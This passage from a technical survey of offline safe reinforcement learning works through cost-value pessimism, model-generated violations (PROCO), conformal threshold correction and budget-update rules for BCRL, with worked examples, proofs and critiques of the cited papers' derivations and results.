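In the example with ten actions of cost 5, suppose that the two networks make independent errors. Taking the larger of their estimates for each action raises the expected minimum from 3.46 to 4.33 and lowers the chance of wrongly admitting the state at a budget of 4 from 82% to 23%. However, it also wrongly excludes safe states more often. If a state's only action has a true cost of 3.7, the chance of wrongly excluding the state rises from 38% with one network to 62% with two.

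When the agent takes the larger of two cost estimates, the result rises by 0.56 standard deviations on average if their errors are independent, but by only 0.18 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Networks that learn from the same records tend to make similar errors, especially where data are missing, so the real benefit is probably smaller than it would be with independent errors.

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) describe taking the larger of two safety estimates in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, but they state in the appendix that they take the smaller for both reward and safety. If their code follows the appendix, the second network makes the test more permissive. In the example, the agent would then in effect minimise over twenty noisy estimates, with an expected minimum of 3.13.

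### Pessimism about generated examples

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, choose the state-action pairs to penalise with a generative model. They first score each recorded pair by the worst discounted cost in the next $H$ steps of its recorded trajectory:

$$F(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.95 for this score and label a pair unsafe if the score exceeds 0.5. If each violation has a cost of 1, every pair with a violation at most 13 steps later is labeled unsafe. The label depends on what the recorded operator did next, so a state from which a better operator could have avoided the violation gets the same label as one from which no operator could.

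A conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce artificial data with requested properties, then generates new pairs. A classifier trained on the labels picks out the unsafe ones. To obtain out-of-distribution pairs, Tao and colleagues request scores and remaining costs just outside the range in the dataset, and keep the pairs that the autoencoder itself reconstructs poorly. The cost network then fits its Bellman targets under a constraint on the set $G$ of generated pairs:

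$$\min_{Q_C}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim G}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\ge q_C.$$

The threshold $q_C$ is meant to be high enough for the policy to avoid these pairs. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, so the upward pressure on the cost estimates can ease once their average reaches $q_C$, whereas a fixed $\alpha$ keeps applying it. But the average can reach $q_C$ while some dangerous pairs still have low estimates. For example, if nine dangerous generated pairs have estimates of 0 and a tenth pair has an estimate of 50, their average satisfies a threshold of 5.

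Tao and colleagues also hold the reward estimates of the generated pairs below a threshold $q_R$. They derive how low it must be for every unsafe action to look worse than every safe one:

$$q_R<r_{\max}-\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}},$$

where $H^*$ is the number of steps before the violation. Their derivation treats $q_R$ as a reward per step, but their training applies it to $Q_R$, which is a sum over many steps. With rewards between −1 and 0, $H^*=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives −1.11, while a safe action can be worth as little as −100. An unsafe action could then meet the threshold and still look better. Dividing the right-hand side by $1-\gamma$ would correct this.

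### Penalties that add up, and what in-sample learning leaves open

The usual objection to penalties is that they inflate the cost values until hardly any state looks safe. Bootstrapping treats a penalty like an extra cost at every step, so penalties accumulate along a trajectory. With $\gamma=0.99$, an increase of 0.05 per step adds up to $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$. At a budget of 4, the safe set would be empty, even if some states never lead to any cost. The agent would then have no safe actions to compare by reward.

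*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains the constraint-conditioned actor-critic of Guo and colleagues, which uses conservative cost estimates, on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with all violations removed from the data. The method kept to the cost limit in only three tasks, where its normalised rewards were 0.00, −1.51 and −1.01, no better than the worst recorded episode. It broke the limit in the other tasks, in one case by a factor of 97. The penalty was therefore too strict in three tasks and too weak in the rest, although data without any violations are an especially hard test for this method.

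In-sample methods need no such penalty and probably avoid the largest errors, but their estimates are not necessarily cautious. Jiang and colleagues introduce expectile regression to suppress unrealistically low estimates, but then correctly explain that the loss pulls the value down towards the safest recorded action. As shown earlier, a low expectile also gives extra weight to underestimates at recorded actions. These underestimates accumulate over steps, as penalties do. If the estimates in every state have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, each step lowers the estimate by 0.086 at $\tau=0.1$, and the total can reach 8.6 at $\gamma=0.99$.

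In-sample learning also cannot detect dangers that are absent from the data. If no recorded step has a cost, every Bellman target is zero, so the learned cost value is zero everywhere and every state looks safe at any budget. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, FISOR, an in-sample method, exceeded the cost limit in all 17 tasks when trained on data without violations.

### Learning about danger without recorded violations

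Data from careful operators probably contain few violations. Xue and colleagues describe robots that a supervisor stops just before a collision. The last recorded states have no violation, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle without the intervention. Their method, PROCO, supplies the missing collisions using a written description of the constraint and a learned model of the environment.

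A large language model first writes a cost function in code. Its instructions include the meaning of the state variables, the safety constraint in plain language, and a request to be stricter than the constraint. Xue and colleagues test the code on up to 100 real unsafe transitions and require it to mark all of them as unsafe. They also check what share of the safe data it marks as unsafe. If that share is outside a chosen range, the language model receives the results and rewrites the function.

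Next, PROCO fits several models of the environment to the recorded transitions. Starting from recorded states, it simulates a few steps of the current policy with random noise added to the actions. It keeps only the simulated trajectories that contain a violation. The models are least reliable where data are missing, so PROCO uses the worst of their predictions in its training target:

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V_h(s')\Big\}.$$

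$\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the models predict. *EpiFlow* (2026) notes that an offline dataset contains only one next state for each transition, so the worst possible next state cannot be identified from the data. PROCO still estimates $V_h$ by expectile regression over the recorded and simulated actions combined.

Xue and colleagues prove that, with an exact minimum over actions, the resulting value is at least as high as the value under any one of the models. If the true environment is among the models, and every doomed state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, then all doomed states have positive values for $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Learned models are never exactly right, so a second theorem gives a weaker bound. For a violation $t$ steps ahead it has the form

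$$Q_h(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min}+\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)]-\gamma^t\,t\,e,$$

where $e$ measures the model error per step. Suppose that the violation is certain, $h$ is −1 or 25, $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=1$. The bound is 19.0 for a violation 5 steps ahead and 3.9 for one 20 steps ahead. From 25 steps on it is negative and guarantees nothing. This is the reason for the strict cost function. By marking states near a violation as unsafe too, it shortens the distance over which the models have to be accurate.

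Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and trained all of them on data without violations. They counted a normalised cost of up to 1 (a total cost of 10 per episode) as safe.

| Method | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
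| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

Safety improved greatly and reward fell sharply, although part of the original reward came from breaking the cost limit. Plain imitation of the safe data broke the limit in every task, with an average cost of 4.44, presumably because small deviations led to states from which the data contain no examples of recovery.

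Another theorem by Xue and colleagues shows that adding PROCO cannot lower the safety value at a recorded state unless the new value marks that state as unsafe. They draw the stronger conclusion that PROCO cannot make the policy less safe, but their results contradict it. In the Walker2d velocity task, adding PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83. A more cautious value does not guarantee a safer policy, because the policy still has to find an action that is actually safe.

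In the remaining experiments, safety became much worse when Xue and colleagues only relabelled the recorded data and simulated nothing. It also got worse when they dropped the request for strictness or the checks on the generated code. Also training the reward values on simulated data preserved safety but reduced reward. Longer simulations made little difference in the velocity tasks, where the models were fairly accurate, but harmed safety in the navigation tasks. Among the language models, GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, but Deepseek R1 gave less safe policies.

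Xue and colleagues compared the safe set PROCO learned with the one learned by a version of FISOR trained on many violations. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when this version classified it as unsafe. The comparison measures agreement between two learned sets, so it cannot reveal errors they share.

The test data may also be more informative than records from real cautious operators. Xue and colleagues made the data by deleting the violations from a varied dataset, which leaves many states close to violations. An operator who always keeps a wide safety margin would record few such states. PROCO's advantage over FISOR also shrank as real violations became available. With all the original unsafe data, adding PROCO still lowered costs, but it also lowered reward.

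### Correcting the threshold after training

Another approach is to accept that the learned values contain errors and test the finished set, as Tayal and colleagues do in their March 2026 preprint. The abstract in the ICML listing for *Safe Flow Q-Learning* includes this step, but the abstract Tayal and colleagues wrote for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026 does not.

They compare the learned value $V_h(s)$ with $V_h^\pi(s)$, the worst violation that occurs when the learned policy actually runs from $s$. The ideal threshold is

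$$\theta^*=\min\{V_h(s):V_h^\pi(s)\ge0\},$$

the lowest learned value at which the policy fails. From every state with a learned value below $\theta^*$, the policy stays safe. Finding $\theta^*$ exactly would require testing every state, so they sample $N$ states whose learned value is at most some $\theta$ and count the failures $k$. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses a calibration sample to bound how often a prediction will be wrong. The set passes if

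$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\eta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the policy fails from a share $\varepsilon$ of the states. When this probability is small, the true share is probably below $\varepsilon$, and $\eta$ is the accepted risk that this conclusion is wrong. With no failures, the condition is $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\eta$. For $\eta=5\%$, certifying a failure share below 1% then takes 299 states, and certifying one below 0.1% takes 2,995.

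The theorem as stated needs two corrections. It defines the observed error rate as $k/N$, which drops the last term of the sum, so a test without failures would certify any $\varepsilon$ after a single state. The proof uses $(k+1)/(N+1)$, which gives the condition above. The theorem also ends with a bound on how often $V_h(s)<0$, which concerns only the learned value. The useful result is the bound on how often $V_h^\pi(s)<0$, one step earlier in the proof. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025) contains an earlier form of this argument.

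The parameter $\eta$ is necessary because the simplest conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) explains that, for one fixed sample, the share of correct predictions follows a Beta distribution. For example, 99 test states without a failure correspond to an average safe share of 99%, but the true share has a $0.99^{99}$, or about 37%, chance of being below 99%.

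Tayal and colleagues found that four of their six environments needed no correction. In the other two, the threshold became −0.07 for the Hopper robot and −0.04 for Walker2D. In these tasks $h$ is the robot's speed minus the speed limit, so the Hopper correction amounts to a margin of about 9% of its limit of 0.74. Their table of settings does not include $\varepsilon$, $\eta$ or $N$, so the strength of the guarantee is unclear. The theorem also treats $\theta$ as fixed in advance, whereas their algorithm chooses it by trying a list of thresholds. Testing the chosen threshold on fresh states would resolve this mismatch.

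The correction comes after training, so it changes which starting states count as safe but not how the agent acts. It also certifies only the safe set of that policy, which may be smaller than the largest possible safe set. The guarantee covers a share of states drawn from the sampling distribution. If the policy fails from 1% of them, for example, those failures may all lie in one narrow channel that ships use every day.

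An offline agent's greatest difficulty is obtaining $V_h^\pi$. In a simulator, it is enough to run the policy from each sampled state. At sea, doing so would involve the trial and error that offline learning is supposed to avoid. Running the policy in a learned model would be harmless, but the certificate would then apply only to the model.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proposes adjusting the test while the agent acts. An error is a step on which the filter lets the agent's usual policy act and the resulting value estimate falls below the threshold. Each error makes the filter stricter, and the long-run error rate stays at or below a chosen level, apart from a term that vanishes with time. A 5% limit would therefore allow 50 errors in a row within 1,000 steps. Errors are also defined by estimated values, so their link to real safety depends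 on the assumption that errors in the estimate tend to accompany real changes in safety.

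## Tracking the remaining budget

The safe state set depends on the remaining budget, which shrinks as the agent incurs costs. The agent therefore needs a rule for updating the budget before it tests its next action. In a deterministic environment, subtracting each cost is exact. With random transitions, subtraction can leave the agent in a state with no safe action, so Brahmanage and Kumar use another rule, which keeps the expected cost within the limit.

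### Why the budget belongs in the state

Suppose two ships reach the entrance to the strait, where crossing the traffic lane incurs a cost of 3 and taking the detour incurs none. Each ship's total undiscounted cost for the voyage is limited to 4. One ship has incurred no cost so far and can cross. The other has incurred a cost of 2 and has to take the detour. Their positions, speeds and headings are the same, so a policy that depends only on these has to treat both ships alike.

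A policy can meet a limit on average cost without tracking past costs, as the policy that crossed with probability 2/3 did with its limit of 2. But such a policy cannot keep every voyage within the limit, and it provides no way to check whether a particular action fits within the remaining budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore add the remaining budget $\delta$ to the agent's state, which becomes the pair $(s,\delta)$. An update rule $g$ gives the next budget, $\delta'=g(s,a,s',\delta)$. A pair is safe if $V_C^*(s)\le\delta$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise reward over the safe actions, and a single trained policy works for every cost limit.

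The idea is older than offline safe reinforcement learning. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) studies budgeted Markov decision processes, in which the user can adjust the cost limit. Earlier methods could solve these only with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Carrara and colleagues showed that the solution is a fixed point of a new Bellman operator, which let them train neural networks on simulated dialogue and driving tasks. According to Brahmanage and Kumar, Sauté RL (Sootla and colleagues, 2022) enforces the total limit through a hard constraint on every step, based on the cost so far. It doesn't estimate future costs to find safe actions, and it has to run the agent online to track the budget.

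Several offline methods also subtract costs, but they take the starting budget from the recordings. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets it to the total cost of the recorded episode. If an episode cost 7 in total and its first step cost 1, the first two budgets are 7 and 6, and the budget always ends at zero. The policy and both critics take this budget as an input. Su and colleagues subtract costs the same way while the agent acts, so a final budget below zero means that the agent broke the limit. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses plain subtraction too, but tracks several candidate pairs of target reward and target cost through the episode.

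Taking the budget from the recorded outcome causes a problem in random environments, because the label then depends partly on chance. In the earlier example, a gamble led to a state without cost nine times out of ten and to permanent violation otherwise, while the steady action always led to one violation. The recordings labelled with a budget of zero therefore contain only successful gambles. A policy trained to imitate them will gamble when its budget is zero, and a critic that takes the same label as an input will learn that gambling at this budget incurs no cost.

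*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces CAPS, a method that trains several policies in advance. At each state, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the cost constraint.

### The direct update

The budget $\delta$ limits the discounted cost from the present state onward. After a step that costs $c$, an amount $\delta-c$ remains in present terms. One step later the discount on future costs is smaller by a factor of $\gamma$, so the same amount becomes

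$$\delta'=\frac{\delta-c}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the budget is 3, and the next three steps cost 1, 0 and 2. The budget changes to 2.22, then 2.47, then 0.52. The total discounted cost is $1+0.81\times2=2.62$, which leaves 0.38 from the original budget of 3. The final budget of 0.52 equals this amount when discounted over three steps, since $0.9^3\times0.52\approx0.38$.

The budget grows on every step that incurs no cost. In the earlier example with four states, this is why a state that leads to permanent violation after 22 steps can belong to $S(1)$. By the time the violation begins, the agent's budget has grown from 1 to 10.2, which is enough for the cost of 10.

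Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the direct update is exact in deterministic environments. If the starting budget is at least $V_C^*(s_0)$, a deterministic policy stays within the cost limit if and only if it takes only safe actions.

1. A safe action always leads to a state that has another safe action. In a deterministic environment, $Q_C^*(s,a)=c+\gamma V_C^*(s')$. If $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$, then $V_C^*(s')=(Q_C^*(s,a)-c)/\gamma\le(\delta-c)/\gamma=\delta'$, so the next state is safe at its new budget.
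2. An agent that takes only safe actions stays within the limit. The update means that $c_t=\delta_t-\gamma\delta_{t+1}$. In the discounted sum of these costs, all the intermediate budgets cancel, which leaves
$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tc_t=\delta_0-\gamma^{T+1}\delta_{T+1}.$$
The last budget is never negative, by part 1, so the sum is at most $\delta_0$ for every $T$.
3. An agent that stays within the limit takes only safe actions. Let $R_t$ be the discounted cost that the agent actually incurs from step $t$ onward. It changes by the same rule as the budget, $R_{t+1}=(R_t-c_t)/\gamma$, so if $R_0\le\delta_0$, then $R_t\le\delta_t$ at every later step. The lowest possible cost cannot exceed the actual one, so $Q_C^*(s_t,a_t)\le R_t\le\delta_t$.

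Part 2 applies to each run separately, so a policy that chooses randomly among safe actions also keeps every run within the limit if the environment is deterministic. By Part 3, the restriction excludes no deterministic policy that meets the limit, so it cannot reduce the reward available to such policies.

### How chance breaks the direct update

With random transitions, the Bellman equation contains an average over next states, and part 1 of the proof fails. Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$ and an action costs 1. It leads with equal probability to a good state, from which the lowest cost value is 0, or to a bad state, from which it is 4. Then

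$$Q_C^*=1+0.9\times\frac{0+4}{2}=2.8.$$

With a budget of 3, the action is safe. The direct update then leaves $(3-1)/0.9=2.22$ whether the next state is good or bad. This is more than the agent needs in the good state, but no action is safe in the bad state, where even the most cautious policy incurs a cost of 4.

Brahmanage and Kumar point out that an agent can still exceed the limit on average if it acts as cautiously as possible whenever it has no safe action. In the example, the agent can spend 2.22 in the good state and has to spend 4 in the bad one, so its expected cost can reach $1+0.9\times(2.22+4)/2=3.8$. It overspends on average because it uses up the remaining budget in the good state and exceeds it in the bad one.

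Another remedy is to require enough budget for the worst next state. The action would then need a budget of $1+0.9\times4=4.6$, so it would be unsafe with a budget of 3. The limit would hold in every run, as the almost-sure reading requires, but the worst next state is hard to estimate from a dataset.

### The soft update

Brahmanage and Kumar keep the expected reading and change the update to

$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

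Each next state receives the lowest cost it requires plus an equal share of the leftover budget. In the example, the leftover is $3-2.8=0.2$, which becomes $0.2/0.9=0.22$ one step later. The new budget is 0.22 in the good state and 4.22 in the bad state, so both states have a safe action. The two budgets average 2.22, the same as under the direct update.

It is easier to see what the rule does by following the slack, $u=\delta-V_C^*(s)$, which is the part of the budget that the most cautious policy would not need. The soft update is equivalent to

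$$u'=\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(u-\big[Q_C^*(s,a)-V_C^*(s)\big]\Big).$$

The term in square brackets is the expected extra cost of choosing action $a$ instead of the action with the lowest expected cost. Only this extra cost reduces the agent's slack, so an agent that always takes the action with the lowest expected cost never loses slack, even if it is unlucky.

The realised cost affects this update only through the estimate $Q_C$, so the rule is vulnerable to errors in the cost critic. If every step costs 1 but the critic estimates a cost value of zero everywhere, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the soft budget grows by about 1% per step despite these costs. A direct budget that starts at 5 becomes negative after six steps, which at least shows that something is wrong.

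The starting budget follows the same principle. If $\delta_{\text{init}}$ is the limit for the whole task, Brahmanage and Kumar set

$$\delta_0=V_C^*(s_0)+\delta_{\text{init}}-\mathbb{E}_s\big[V_C^*(s)\big],$$

where the expectation is over starting states. If half of all voyages start in a state with a lowest cost of 0 and half in a state with a lowest cost of 4, a limit of 3 gives starting budgets of 1 and 5. The average is 3, but voyages from the difficult harbour may exceed 3 routinely. Brahmanage and Kumar show that in a deterministic environment the soft rules reduce to the direct ones. For the update this is always true, but for the starting budget it requires that all starting states have the same lowest cost.

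### Why the expected cost stays within the budget

Let $J_h(s,\delta)$ be the expected discounted cost over the next $h+1$ steps of a policy that takes only safe actions. Brahmanage and Kumar prove by induction that $J_h(s,\delta)\le\delta$ for every safe pair $(s,\delta)$.

1. The agent never leaves the safe set. If $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$, the leftover is not negative, so $\delta'\ge V_C^*(s')$ whatever the next state is.
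2. The claim is true for one step. Future costs are never negative, so $c(s,a)\le Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$.
3. If the claim is true for $h+1$ steps, it is also true for one step more. For each safe action,
$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[J_h(s',\delta')\big]\;\le\;c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\delta']\;=\;c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_C^*(s')\big]+\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)\;=\;\delta.$$
The last equality holds because $c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_C^*(s')]$ equals $Q_C^*(s,a)$ by the Bellman equation.
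4. The same bound applies to every horizon, so it also applies to the infinite sum.

The starting budgets average $\delta_{\text{init}}$, so the policy's expected cost over all starting states is at most $\delta_{\text{init}}$. This requires $\delta_{\text{init}}$ to be at least the average of $V_C^*$ over starting states, since otherwise no policy could meet the limit.

In the published proof, the induction claim covers every action, but its first step covers only safe ones. The claim is false in general because an unsafe action can have an immediate cost above $\delta$. The theorem does not depend on the claim for unsafe actions, since the policy never takes them.

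The proof also holds for values other than the exact minimum $V_C^*$, as long as they are non-negative, $Q_C=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C(s')]$, and every state has an action whose $Q_C$ is no higher than $V_C$. Expectile values meet these conditions if the networks fit them perfectly, because an expectile is a weighted average of the recorded actions' values. The upward bias of expectiles therefore shrinks the safe set without weakening the guarantee, but fitting errors do weaken it because they break the equation between $Q_C$ and $V_C$.

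### What the guarantee permits and excludes

The theorem limits only the average cost. In the example, a run through the bad state can cost $1+0.9\times4.22=4.8$, which is 60% over the budget of 3, while a run through the good state costs at most 1.2. Over many random steps, single runs can deviate much further. Since costs are never negative, at most a tenth of runs can cost ten times the budget or more, but this is a weak assurance if each unit of cost is a near-collision.

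The soft update also excludes some policies that meet the average limit. Suppose the good state has a high-reward action with a cost value of 0.4, and no action in the bad state is better than its lowest-cost one. Taking the high-reward action would give an expected cost of $1+0.9\times(0.4+4)/2=2.98$, which is within the budget of 3. But the agent has a budget of only 0.22 in the good state, so the rule forbids the action. The other 0.22 of leftover budget goes to the bad state, where it can't increase the reward. A better rule would give more of the leftover to the states where it increases reward the most, but the budget would then depend on the reward, which Brahmanage and Kumar deliberately avoid.

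With several kinds of cost, the agent tracks and updates a separate budget for each. The guarantee then no longer follows, because a safe state may have no safe action, as in the earlier example with collisions and fuel.

### Training with sampled budgets

A dataset records states, actions, rewards and costs, but not budgets. Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability reinforcement learning), supplies the budgets during training.

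1. The cost critic learns $Q_C$ and $V_C$ from the recorded transitions by expectile regression, ignoring the reward.
2. For each transition $(s,a,s')$ in a training batch, the algorithm draws a budget $\delta$ uniformly between $Q_C(s,a)$ and the highest possible cost value, $\delta_{\max}=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The recorded action is therefore safe at that budget, according to the critic.
3. The update rule gives the next budget $\delta'$. The result is an augmented transition from $(s,\delta)$ to $(s',\delta')$ with the original action and reward.
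4. Ordinary implicit Q-learning trains the reward values on the augmented transitions, with the budget as an extra input. The target for $Q_R(s,\delta,a)$ is $r+\gamma V_R(s',\delta')$.
5. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose reward value is above $V_R(s,\delta)$.

In the example, $Q_C$ is 2.8 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 10 if no step costs more than 1. If the algorithm draws a budget of 3, the next budget is 0.22 or 4.22, depending on which next state the dataset contains. If it draws 7, the next budget is 4.67 or 8.67. So one recorded transition can serve as an example for many budgets.

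The method never discards a transition, because every action is safe at some budget. A dangerous action with a cost value of 60, for example, appears only with budgets of 60 or more. The budget depends only on the state, the action and the cost critic, not on how the recorded episode ended, so the labels don't reveal the outcome.

Uniform sampling draws few small budgets, which is a drawback when the limits of interest are small. With $c_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, budgets range up to 100. For an action with a cost value of zero, only about 1% of the draws are below 1, or roughly five in a batch of 512 transitions. The reward values and the policy may therefore be least accurate at the strictest budgets.

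Brahmanage and Kumar run these steps in a single loop, updating every network on each batch. Their method therefore starts learning the reward values while the cost estimates are still poor. They report average training times of 7 to 18 minutes on one graphics card, compared with two to three hours for some other methods, though they call the comparison approximate.

### Unsafe actions are excluded only implicitly

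The theorem assumes that the policy gives unsafe actions zero probability. No rule enforces this in the trained policy, but its training examples never pair an action with a budget below that action's estimated cost. Brahmanage and Kumar argue that offline learning keeps the policy close to these examples, and they report that they needed no extra penalty.

A neural network generalises across budgets, though. An action with a cost value of 5 appears in training at budgets of 5 and above, and the network will probably make it about as likely at 4.9. A small excess like this does little harm, but the method does not limit its size. The policy also has no training examples for states paired with a budget below $V_C(s)$, and the algorithm has no fallback for them.

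The agent could test actions explicitly by generating several and rejecting those with $Q_C(s,a)>\delta$. However, some of these actions may be missing from the data, so the test would bring back the unreliable estimates that in-sample learning avoids.

### Converting an episode limit into a discounted budget

The benchmark limits the total undiscounted cost of an episode with finitely many steps, whereas the theorem concerns discounted cost over an infinite future. When BCRL acts, it therefore uses neither the direct nor the soft update. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode and $C_t$ the undiscounted cost so far. At each step, the agent computes a new budget from the episode limit $\delta_{\text{init}}$:

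$$\delta_t=\frac{\delta_{\text{init}}-C_t}{H-t}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H-t}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first factor is the rest of the limit divided by the number of remaining steps. The second factor is the discounted sum of a cost of 1 on each of those steps. Brahmanage and Kumar credit the idea to earlier work, including CAPS.

For a limit of 10 over 1,000 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, the first factor is 0.01 and the second is almost exactly 100, so the starting budget is about 1.0. The table compares this rule with the direct update from the same starting budget.

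| Situation | Rule used by BCRL | Direct update |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step, which cost 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| After 500 steps without cost | 1.99 | 152 |
| After 990 steps without cost | 9.56 | about 21,000 |

The direct update would be unsuitable here. A single early cost would use up the whole budget, although the episode limit allows nine more. If an agent incurred no cost for half the episode, its budget would rise above 100, the highest possible cost value, and would no longer constrain it. BCRL's rule follows the episode limit much more closely and, unlike the soft update, also responds to the costs the agent incurs.

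But the theorem does not cover this rule. The reward values are also slightly wrong for it, because BCRL learned them assuming that the budget changes by the direct or soft update. If the agent exceeds its limit, the formula gives a negative budget, which never occurs in training.

The two versions of BCRL choose actions by the same rule and differ only in the next budgets they use in training. Brahmanage and Kumar use the soft version for the two robot families, which they consider random, and the direct version for MetaDrive, which they consider deterministic. In MetaDrive, the direct version had an average normalised reward of 0.69 and a normalised cost of 0.81, compared with 0.48 and 0.52 for the soft version. With exact values, the two updates would be identical in a deterministic environment. If MetaDrive is deterministic, the gap must come from errors in the cost critic, which affect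 the soft update more.

The conversion is accurate only if costs are spread evenly over time. Suppose that a hazard costs 1 on each of five consecutive steps. If it is directly ahead, its discounted cost is 4.9, which exceeds the starting budget of 1.0, so the agent has to avoid it even though the episode limit of 10 would allow it. If the same hazard is unavoidable but 300 steps away, its discounted cost is only 0.24 and the state looks safe. When the agent gets there without incurring any cost, its budget is 1.43, which is less than 4.9, so it no longer has a safe action.

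More generally, episodes with a discounted cost of 1.0 can have very different total costs. A single cost on the first step gives this value, but so do costs on each of the last 540 or so steps of a 1,000-step episode.

### Reconstructing the undiscounted cost

In their paper on C2IQL (constraint-conditioned implicit Q-learning), Liu and colleagues say that inaccurate discounted approximations of this kind hinder performance. They add a cost reconstruction model, which derives the undiscounted total cost from discounted values, so that they can compare it directly with an episode limit without assuming that costs are spread evenly. Their policy also takes the limit as an input, so it can adapt to different limits, as BCRL's can.

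Very different total costs can have the same discounted value, so no formula can recover the total from that value alone. A reconstruction model needs more information, such as discounted values at several discount factors or the typical timing of costs in the dataset. A model that relies on typical timing is likely to be least accurate when the new policy incurs costs at different times than the behaviour policy did.

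C2IQL estimates the cost of its own reward-seeking policy, whereas BCRL estimates the lowest achievable cost. BCRL therefore relies on the budget to limit any cost the agent incurs beyond that minimum, so its test is only as accurate as its record of the remaining budget. On the DSRL benchmark, Liu and colleagues report higher rewards than the methods they compared against, while staying within the cost limits.

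### Testing the parts separately

To measure how much reward the soft update loses, Brahmanage and Kumar compared it with the exact optimum in a small grid world. The agent moves in four directions, receives a reward of −1 per step, and finishes when it reaches a target cell. With probability $p$ it moves as intended, and otherwise it moves in one of the other three directions. They knew all the transition probabilities, so they could compute the best policy under the average limit by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

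They also solved their own version of the problem exactly. They divided the budget into bins, removed unsafe states and actions, and applied linear programming to what remained. If rounding the budget took the agent outside the safe set, it switched to the action with the lowest cost value.

Under two different budgets, both policies met the cost limit at every noise level where any policy could. The soft update earned slightly less reward, but the gap closed as $p$ approached 1. This is consistent with the theory, since the two updates are identical without noise. The experiment tests only the budget rule, because it uses no dataset or neural networks and explicitly bans unsafe actions. It also covers only one small environment, and the soft update could lose more reward where high-reward actions are available only after good luck.

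As described earlier, Brahmanage and Kumar measured what share of the recorded actions the cost critic judges safe at each budget. By the conversion formula, a budget of 5 in a 1,000-step episode corresponds to an episode limit of 50. A budget of 15 corresponds to a limit of 150, almost twice the loosest limit in the benchmark, so it is not surprising that the critic judged nearly all actions safe at 15. The strictest Safety-Gymnasium limit, 20, corresponds to a starting budget of 2. The AntCircle result is more informative because its episodes have 500 steps, so a budget of 5 corresponds to a limit of about 25, which is within the tested range. At that budget, the critic rejected 35% of the recorded actions.

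The earlier test with partly trained cost critics also included intermediate amounts of training. In the two CarCircle tasks, even 80% of the full training was not enough to keep the cost within the limit:

| Task | Cost at 20% | Cost at 50% | Cost at 80% | Cost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
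| HopperVelocity | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

In CarCircle1, the reward fell from 0.68 to 0.50 as the critic's training increased from 20% to 100%, so the policy with the less-trained critic got more reward by exceeding the cost limit. Costs in the CarCircle tasks did not fall steadily.

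## Learning set membership by classification

The methods described so far estimate a number for each state, such as a cost value, and compare it with a threshold. Wang and Zhang instead train a classifier to predict whether a state belongs to the zero-violation set. Their method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), uses labels of 0 and 1 no matter how far ahead a violation lies, unlike discounted values, which shrink with that distance.

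### Removing states round by round

MoViL builds on a procedure from control theory. It starts with all the states that have no present violation and repeatedly removes those from which no action leads back into the current set:

$$K_0=\{s:\ s\text{ has no violation}\},\qquad K_{k+1}=\{s\in K_k:\ \text{some action leads from }s\text{ into }K_k\}.$$

The set $K_k$ contains the states from which some policy avoids violations now and for the next $k$ steps. If transitions are random, the action has to lead into $K_k$ with probability 1.

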